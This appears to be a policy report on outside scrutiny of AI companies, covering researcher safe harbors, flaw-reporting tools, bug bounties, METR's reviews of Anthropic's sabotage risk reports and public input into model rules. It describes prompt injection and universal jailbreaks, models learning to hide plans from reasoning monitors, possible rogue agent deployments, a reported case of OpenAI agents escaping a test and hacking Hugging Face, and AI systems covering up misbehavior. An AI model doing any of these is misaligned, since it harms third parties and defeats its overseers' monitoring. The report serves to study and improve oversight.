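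In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programs for other companies, published standard wording that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims against them. These commitments closely follow the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announcement did not mention account bans or name any adopters, although it listed Anthropic among HackerOne's customers. If companies adopted the same wording, a researcher who tests five companies' models would no longer have to interpret five policies.

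American legislators have not provided legal protection for these researchers either. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that ten state bills on advanced AI regulate developers but contain no safe harbor, even for researchers who only use AI to find ordinary security holes.

Researchers also need money, because a thorough test can involve many thousands of paid queries. In 2024, some developers gave selected researchers free or subsidized use through access programs. Longpre and colleagues complained that the developers often didn't notify rejected applicants, and that knowing someone at the company seemed to help. Some bug bounty programs, which pay people for reporting faults, now also provide free access. Anthropic gives the researchers it accepts into its safety bounty a free version of its latest model, but they may use it only for authorized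 testing of Anthropic's own safeguards. Researchers with other questions, such as whether the model gives worse medical advice in Swahili, need other funding.

### One leak in three chatbots

Researchers who are protected from bans and lawsuits still need to know where to send their reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by many of the same people, called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs with safe harbors, and a shared body to pass each report to every affected developer. A shared body matters because AI companies often train on similar data with similar methods, so their models can have the same flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a body could work. Companies and agencies would subscribe to tags, so Meta, for instance, would automatically receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models.

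Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) built a tool for reporting flaws in AI systems after consulting 49 specialists, including staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. One collected 7 pieces of information and another up to 53, and only three allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same fault.

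Suppose Inês, a researcher, is studying how chatbots lay out business documents. She asks three companies' chatbots for 40 sample invoices each. Ten of the 120 invoices, including at least one from each chatbot, contain the same phone number. She looks it up and finds that it is the home number of a retired plumber, whose old invoices are presumably in all three companies' training data. With FLARE-AI, she would report this roughly as follows.

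1. Inês stops testing, as the usual rules require once a flaw exposes somebody's personal data. Fortunately she already has enough examples to estimate how often it happens.
2. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? (Not as far as she knows.) Could someone with bad intentions use it? (Possibly, to look for other people's numbers.) Does it involve sexual abuse material showing children? (No. If it did, the tool would direct her to the proper authorities and accept nothing further, since even sending the evidence could be a crime.)
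3. Her answers determine which other questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, but she also gives the exact model versions, whether she used the website or an app, and her country. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they need these details and that most existing forms omit them.
4. The tool suggests which company policies the leak may violate and produces a report that both people and software can read. Inês can download it and send it to nobody. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.
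5. Because she has tagged three models, the tool proposes all three developers as recipients, along with a coordination center and some public databases of AI faults. She removes the databases for now and replaces the plumber's number with a placeholder.
6. Each company checks the report. A filter that blocks this one number might take a day. Finding out why the models repeat private numbers, and training them not to, could take until the next model.
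7. After the agreed period, Inês publishes her findings without the number, and a fourth company, whose chatbot she never tried, checks its own.

Without such a tool, she would have to find and complete three forms with different questions, and she might give up after the first. The tool would make it more likely that someone reports a flaw and that the right companies receive the report, but it can't make them act on it. In June 2026 it was still a demonstration, and several organizations had promised to cooperate. Researchers had tried early versions on real flaws they had already found, but the team had not yet measured whether the tool led to more reports or faster handling.

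### What companies pay for

Inês probably wouldn't earn much from her report. Companies pay mainly for flaws that resemble break-ins, and for a few extremely dangerous ones.

| Program | What earns a reward | Who can take part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls | Public program | From $250 |
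| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak past its biology safeguards | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | Up to $25,000 |
| Anthropic, model safety | A universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information on biological threats | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | Up to $35,000 |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI, leaks of users' data, theft of a model | Public program | Up to $20,000 |
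| OpenAI, ordinary security | Vulnerabilities in its software | Public program | Up to $172,000 with bonuses |

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give an answer its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of questions. Anthropic's bug bounty program has grown since August 2024, when it offered invited researchers up to $15,000. Anthropic opened another invite-only round in May 2025 and also began accepting reports of biology jailbreaks that people had found on social media or other public sites. The current terms are in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI had already run private bounties on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 when it opened its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April to June. It later moved that program to GPT-5.6.

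OpenAI (2026) announced its public safety bounty in March. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it is too high. An attack that works one time in ten doesn't qualify, yet if 10,000 people's agents read the page, about 1,000 agents would obey the attacker.

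OpenAI's results so far are modest. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the safety program had paid for reports of six flaws since July 2025, which suggests that it ran for months before the public announcement. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The post suggests that OpenAI's systems were most likely already fairly robust, but that few people may have known about the program or OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected and why, so the count doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the six flaws.

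OpenAI's security bounty pays far more. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium to critical findings had more than quadrupled on average. Piao and colleagues had already found that no company in their sample paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst traditional flaw.

They also counted which AI flaws companies accepted. Nine policies explicitly included unauthorized access to data and none excluded it, but only 3 of 11 accepted jailbreaks. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every one may be impossible. This reasoning makes sense when a user tricks a chatbot into being rude, but much less when the chatbot gives instructions for making a pathogen, which could harm other people. OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, have separate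 programs for that case. Policies were about evenly split on harmful outputs, and six of the seven that mentioned hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) excluded them. Yet most publicly recorded AI incidents involving these companies concern the content that models produce. Companies may handle such reports through other channels, but a researcher who spends a month documenting such flaws usually won't be paid for it.

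### A legal right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers in the EU a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't have to rely entirely on companies' goodwill. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a regulator can request data that isn't public if their project would help people understand risks to society, such as threats to elections or public health, or assess the company's measures against those risks. Article 40(12) lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, use publicly accessible data from these services without being vetted.

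At least part of ChatGPT now falls under this right. The European Commission's announcement of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million EU users counts only those who use ChatGPT to search the web. Most people mainly chat with it, and it is unclear whether the law covers conversations that involve no search. The Commission doesn't appear to have separated search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, which would open it to researchers' requests.

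For example, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, draw readers away from news sites. Only Google has complete records of what users saw and clicked, so outside testing could not answer that question.

The provision on public data will probably help less with chatbots than with social networks, because chatbot conversations are private. Article 40 also provides data rather than permission to attack a model, so a researcher who tries to provoke ChatGPT into giving dangerous advice could still breach the terms of service. But vetted access could in principle show how often ordinary users receive such advice. This is arguably more important, and testers can't find it out from their own accounts.

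### Misuse, junk reports and dangerous details

Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon could pretend to be a researcher. A legal safe harbor offers that person little, because it protects only people who follow the rules, report what they find and stay within the law. HackerOne excludes research done for extortion, and advises companies and researchers who disagree about good faith to look to common practice in security research. That advice may not resolve disputes over AI. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed widely even on whether to warn a company before publishing.

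The danger of misuse is a stronger argument against protecting researchers from bans. A company has to decide what to do about an account while the requests are still arriving, and a researcher's requests can look exactly like an attacker's. Vetting by universities would help, but an artist like Southen might struggle to get approved. Shutting out some legitimate researchers is justified for biological weapons, since few people need to run those tests and a mistake could be catastrophic. The danger is much smaller in tests for plagiarism, bias or privacy, where a prompt appeal after a suspension should usually be enough.

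Companies also receive a growing number of worthless reports, many of them generated with AI. In July 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bug bounty into a public and a private program after a flood of such reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). By October, Google had frozen its bounty for open-source software (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). These programs cover ordinary software, but people can invent a chatbot flaw just as easily. FLARE-AI could make the problem worse, because it would let someone send a bad report to dozens of recipients at once.

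Companies can respond by demanding better evidence. OpenAI now pays extra for high-quality security reports, especially those that reliably demonstrate the bug, and gives larger bonuses to people at higher levels of its loyalty program. This is better than closing the channel or admitting only invited researchers, which would also shut out newcomers with good reports. Asking for a reliable demonstration works less well for flaws that appear only occasionally, as the plumber's number did. For those, a company could ask for the full set of outputs and run the same requests itself.

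Finally, a published flaw can help attackers. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce warns the developer before publishing a flaw that could soon cause concrete harm and that the developer can feasibly fix. These flaws include the most severe safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce doesn't apply this rule to most problems with a model's behavior, because always making researchers wait for a fix would let a company delay bad news indefinitely. If nobody can yet fix a dangerous flaw, a researcher could still publish which models have it and how serious it is, but withhold how to exploit it.

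Anthropic's bounty is much more restrictive. Participants may not disclose any jailbreak they find without Anthropic's permission, even after the company has fixed it. A researcher who suspects that a competitor's model has the same weakness would therefore need Anthropic's consent to warn the competitor.

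## Does outside scrutiny change what AI companies do?

Outside reviewers have persuaded AI companies to correct safety claims and fix some flaws. Cases in which a review demonstrably reduced harm are much harder to find. The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed drafts of several of these reports and published its objections, so readers can compare them with Anthropic's revisions.

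### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic started with a trial report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the report as practice for requirements that the company's safety policy might later impose. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day. In March 2026, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about the danger of AI automating research.

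| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of it | Main objection | After Anthropic's revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Very low risk | Agreed | A model could have bad aims without writing about them in its reasoning | Issues fell from 23 to 12 |
| March 2026, sabotage | Very low risk | Agreed | The model may have recognized tests, and little evidence set a limit on its abilities | METR dropped 8 issues |
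| May 2026, automated research | Very low risk | Agreed, but because of other evidence | The report relied on a weak staff survey | METR still found the evidence inadequate |

METR accepted the conclusion every time, so none of these reviews tested what Anthropic would do if a reviewer told it that a model was too dangerous.

The best example of an outsider catching a problem comes from 2025, when METR read the full text of an Anthropic report and a draft review by the company's own stress-testing team. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including one about training pressure on the model's written reasoning. If a company penalizes a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to leave such plans out of its reasoning while still acting on them, and anyone who monitors the reasoning will miss them. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been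 negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

This case reaches the second level of evidence, since Anthropic changed something because an outsider asked, but the only certain change was a correction to a document. METR also recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure of this kind, and found it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps in that direction for future models. Those steps could make the models easier to monitor, which would matter far more than the correction.

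The episode also shows the danger of relying on a company's written answers, even honest ones. METR had planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It interviewed only one before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The drop from 23 issues to 12 is harder to interpret. Some of the 12 in the final review were new, so more than 11 of the original issues no longer appeared. METR says Anthropic addressed many of its points, but the stress-testing team was reviewing the report at the same time and may have prompted some of the changes.

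The eight issues that METR dropped in March 2026 all concerned the argument in the report, rather than faults in the model or its safeguards. For instance, Anthropic had not spelled out what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR separately recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of use to closer to 100%. Adopting that recommendation would probably do more for safety than all the edits to the report, but the count of issues would not include it.

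The March review also came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, which had already been in public use for weeks. The absence of a major incident in that time is reasonable evidence about the risk, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without it.

METR also objected to how Anthropic had used a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 participants believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. In May, METR found another problem with Anthropic's survey evidence, which was that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

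In May, METR reviewed a conclusion in Anthropic's report that it would probably have rejected on the report's evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. The review led Anthropic to plan revisions, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which considered those revisions, repeated that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

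METR mostly approved of the redactions in Anthropic's two sabotage reports. It judged the 2025 redactions justified, and at its suggestion Anthropic told readers more about what it had removed from a comparison of its models. Anthropic cut five passages from the 2026 report. METR thought publishing them would have some downside for the company and tell the public little about the risk, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them.

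Anthropic could also have vetoed the March review but didn't, and METR reworded only one minor issue to protect confidential information. But when a company can veto reviews, readers can't assume that the published ones are typical of those evaluators wrote. It is somewhat reassuring that METR published such a critical review in May.

### Flaws in products

Testing a product can lead to a fix more directly than reviewing a report. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of flaws. The US findings are a clear case of the second level, because outsiders reported specific faults and the company changed the product. Companies also like to publicize cases of this sort.

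Companies can also decline this kind of testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to the British institute. In December, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both can be true, because developers decide which models to hand over. The flaws that the institute found therefore can't show how many it would have found in the models it didn't get.

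METR has also found faults in the companies' internal safeguards. METR's *Updates* records two three-week exercises in 2026 in which testers discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. These exercises complete only the first two of the five steps between a fault and a working fix. To judge the rest, outsiders would need to know which vulnerabilities the companies repaired and whether the repairs held.

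### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR had already sent the companies private reports that included tentative recommendations, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026).

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the AI agents the four companies used internally may have been able to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person knowing, and may have had a reason to try. METR also states that, except where noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. By November, METR was working with much deeper access at Anthropic, but the company cut most of the best evidence, so giving an evaluator more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence.

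The report is good evidence that rival companies will cooperate with the same evaluator, which puts it at the lowest level. It can't easily show more, because the recommendations went to the companies privately and outsiders can't check them against what the companies did next. Companies could also leave at any point without public notice, and METR would have treated them as never having taken part. That rule probably made recruiting easier, but it also means readers can't tell whether another company joined, disliked its private report and left.

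### The argument over Anthropic's speed

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. The gap affected its estimate of chemical and biological risks. METR's earlier reviews had not covered those risks, and a reviewer asked to look for sabotage is unlikely to find a broken content filter.

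Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* criticized the Trust for not doing so. METR later reviewed two sections of the August report, and in November it published its wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR's headline figure, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, depends a good deal on the choice of data. The main measurement uses a score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks produce anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other developers' models lowers the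 figure to 1.4. The redacted evidence may not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Even so, outsiders learned something from the assessment that they could not have learned from public products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump and otherwise kept to its old pace, but the unreleased models rule that out. According to Mowshowitz, the report led many people to expect self-improving AI sooner, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same.

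Outside scrutiny can usefully change outsiders' minds without changing the company. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the company "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious, but White did not mention the threshold (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Acknowledging that Anthropic had crossed it would have committed the company to much more.

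White was replying to Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, who had asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic refused, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked on the same day, 4 December, for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, because Anthropic's stated worry is mainly about publication. A confidential copy can still leak, but a committee could reduce that risk by reading the report on Anthropic's premises. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

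### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, three and a half weeks after METR published its assessment, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

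Amodei said the training delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. White linked the speed of AI progress to Amodei's September call for companies to slow down, and described Anthropic's recent voluntary steps as moves toward the principles in the new essay. Neither credited METR in these explanations. METR's staff had been working at Anthropic since August, so their findings could have influenced the decision before publication, but Anthropic could equally have reached it from its own data. The delay is a real change in company behavior, but there is no good evidence that outside scrutiny caused it.

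Its effect on risk may also be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves with the extra time. If the company closes a serious security hole in those six weeks, the delay could reduce risk by much more than a three-day postponement would.

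### The Hugging Face incident

Companies choose what invited reviewers examine, but an accident can lead outsiders to ask about other things. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) is a letter of 4 September from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, to the UK's AI minister. The letter says that in July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorized message board, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

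It is unclear from the letter who noticed the intrusion first, which is crucial for judging how well the safeguards worked. If Hugging Face did, OpenAI's monitoring had missed its own agents attacking another company. If OpenAI did, the important question is how quickly it warned Hugging Face. On 28 July, METR set out the questions an outside investigation of this sort of misbehavior should answer, the access it might need and how it should share the results.

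Lawmakers were still seeking details in September. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Hawley wanted Sam Altman to answer 16 questions. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands from senators of both parties.

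OpenAI has acknowledged that the breach was serious, and it had already investigated the breach internally when Hawley started his investigation. It denies breaking the law. When the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued, OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

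The critics blame OpenAI's management and the lack of regulation. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless". At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. He said Altman had declined to appear. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer-access law. It seeks a court order, rather than money, to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) calls on Congress to investigate the wider failures, with a view to regulation.

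All this shows that outsiders used the means they had, which is evidence at the lowest level. To show that they also made OpenAI's agents safer, someone would have to compare the company's safeguards before and after the pressure, and separate its effect from that of the internal investigation. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president urged lawmakers to rely on solid facts about what AI systems have done.

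Outsiders may become more important in detecting such incidents. TechSpot reported in September that researchers had uncovered more rogue AI activity, though a discovery doesn't show that anyone fixed the cause. In October, METR warned that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. If an agent can delete the records of its actions at the company that runs it, the best remaining evidence may be on the victim's computers.

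### What a fair comparison would require

None of these cases has a comparison group. Anthropic corrected its report after METR's questions, but nobody knows what its own stress-testing team would have caught with another month. Comparing companies that invite evaluators with those that don't would be misleading. Careful companies may be more willing to invite them, which would make outside review look effective even if it achieved nothing. But evaluators may also concentrate on the companies with the most powerful models, which would make review look useless or even harmful.

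Assigning evaluators by lottery would solve that problem, but there are so few leading developers that the results would be hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose that two of four similar companies get evaluators and that the four have four serious incidents in total over the next year. If evaluators made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance (0.5⁴) that all four incidents happened at the two companies without them. Even that result probably wouldn't persuade many people to reorganize the industry.

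It would be easier to run the lottery inside a company. Suppose a developer lists 40 safeguards, randomly chooses 20 for outside testing, and fixes what the testers report. A second team then tests all 40 without knowing which were chosen. If it finds flaws in 12 of the safeguards that weren't chosen and only 4 of those that were, luck is a poor explanation, because a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance only about once in 90 tries. This would measure how many flaws remain rather than how much harm they cause, but that is still much closer to what matters than the number of edits to a report.

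An easier improvement would be for evaluators and companies to publish every recommendation with the company's response, leaving out details that would help attackers. METR did something similar in October 2025 for gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download, by describing its recommendations and how OpenAI followed up. If companies did this routinely, readers would also learn which advice the companies rejected.

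## What say do civil society and the public have?

Before evaluators and security researchers can look for faults in an AI system, someone has to decide what counts as a fault. For example, they have to decide whether a chatbot should write erotica for adults or a speech for a politician. Technical skill alone can't settle such questions, and a few companies currently answer them for everyone who uses their products. These companies have begun to ask the public and civil society groups for their opinions, but rarely let them help make the decision.

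### Four degrees of influence

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 paper "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" ranks procedures by how much power they give ordinary people. A packed public meeting ranks low if officials can ignore it. Arnstein used eight rungs, from manipulation up to citizen control, but four levels are enough to compare what AI companies do. The table applies them to a company deciding whether its chatbot should tell parents how much painkiller to give a child.

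| Degree | What the company does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Publishes its rule about doses | The company |
| Consulting | Surveys 1,000 parents, then writes the rule | The company |
| Deciding together | Writes the rule with a panel of parents, and needs the panel's agreement | Both |
| Handing over control | Lets the panel write the rule, and follows it | The panel |

Arnstein's ladder of participation has a rung called placation, between consulting people and deciding with them. At this level, officials appoint people to a committee and hear their advice but keep the right to reject it. Corporate advisory councils usually work this way.

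The ladder measures how much power the public has, not how good the decision is. A company that consulted nobody could set a medical dose correctly where a panel with full control would get it wrong. But the degree of power matters most when the public wants something that would cost the company money, because a company that only consults can ignore the answer.

### How public input can enter a model

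In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organization, asked a sample of Americans to write the rules for a chatbot. The two organizations believe the result was the first language model fine-tuned on principles supplied by the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which builds on a training method called Constitutional AI. In this method, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model uses it to choose the better answer in each pair. Those choices then guide the training. For the experiment, the researchers replaced Anthropic's list with the public's.

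1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. Its tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because the pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants voted on statements about how the AI should behave, using a modified version of Polis, a platform for online deliberation. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. After casting 30 votes, a participant could add new ones for others to vote on. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
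3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and irrelevant ones, which left 275. One that they removed was "The AI should report illegal activity", since a principle can't give a model the means to report anything.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement, and took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The effective cutoff was a score of 0.723.
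5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates in step 4 stops a large group from outvoting a small one. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with a statement, it scores about 0.77 (0.90 × 0.85) and passes. If 98% of the first group but only 40% of the second agree, it scores 0.39 and fails. It would fail even if the first group were twice as large as the second, in which case 79% of all participants would agree with it.

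*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, since the principles also govern people who disagreed with them. The scoring reduces this problem, but a statement could pass with the support of everyone in one group and 73% of the other, and it would still apply to the remaining 27%.

The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test called BBQ. In this test, a model might read about an old man and a young man setting up a phone, then have to answer which of them struggled. If the story doesn't include that information, the model should answer that it can't tell, but a biased model picks the old man. The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, which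 the public constitution specifically mentioned.

The safety result is less clear. In comparisons by human raters, the models' scores differed by 22 points, which barely reached statistical significance. On the researchers' scale, that gap means raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53 times in 100. But the paper labels the score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in a table, so readers can't be sure which model did better.

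All of these are tests of a model's answers. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether people who used the public model were harmed less, and had no direct way to check how closely the model followed its principles. To measure harm, a company could give each model to a randomly chosen group of users and compare, for example, how often disabled job seekers received worse advice than others.

About half of the concepts in the public constitution already overlapped with Anthropic's own, but *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that the company adopted only one publicly voted principle, on disability rights, in its later models. This is consulting, because participants could propose principles but had no power over the final model. Participants had been told in the instructions that the process would produce rules to train a chatbot, and that the researchers wanted their AI to behave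 in line with the public's values. They could reasonably have expected more of the new rules to reach the chatbots people use.

### What OpenAI changed after its survey

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries gave opinions on the behavior the Model Spec describes. Roughly a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language.

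OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects and asked them to rank four possible answers to each, rather than comment on the rules directly. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

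The 80% figure depends on an AI model's interpretation of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. It may therefore have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like.

OpenAI looked for possible rule changes in two ways. A reasoning model found patterns in the disagreements and tested new wording, and a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. For one conversation, the researcher could infer that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals, but OpenAI did not check with the participants that the final versions matched what they had meant.

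One change OpenAI adopted clarified its rule on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old rule allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows content for a broad audience even when it concerns a specific politician or party, as long as it doesn't exploit particular people's characteristics to manipulate them. OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that had substantial support. Many participants wanted more tailored political content, but OpenAI cited the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said needed more research and product work first.

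OpenAI had good reasons for caution. A participant who ranks one tailored campaign message can't see the effect of sending a million of them, and participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on the chatbot. But these are faults in how OpenAI asked the question, and it could have explained the risks and asked again. OpenAI also said it would be less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules, which gives the public the least influence over the rules that users and other companies can't override.

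OpenAI returned to the same participants' responses in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published around 15,000 criteria, many in the participants' own words, for judging answers to 986 prompts. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. The team then had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer that scored better on the criteria in slightly over 60% of individual comparisons, against 50% expected by chance.

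These criteria help explain why people prefer one answer to another, but they don't give participants any more power. OpenAI offers the criteria as a research tool and says they represent the participants' views rather than its own.

### General agreement and specific disputes

Americans in the Anthropic experiment mostly agreed. The typical statement divided them about as much as an 88-to-12 vote with no passes would. But *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyzed preferences that an earlier project had collected from people in many countries, and concluded that the search for a single aligned model rests on "an illusion of consensus". People openly disagreed about how human-like an AI should be and which guardrails it should have.

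Much of the difference probably comes from the questions asked. Nearly everyone wants an AI to be respectful and honest, but people may disagree when honesty requires telling someone that their religion's account of history is wrong. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants to choose between conflicting principles, and left those choices to the model. A company could therefore adopt every popular principle and still make all the controversial decisions itself.

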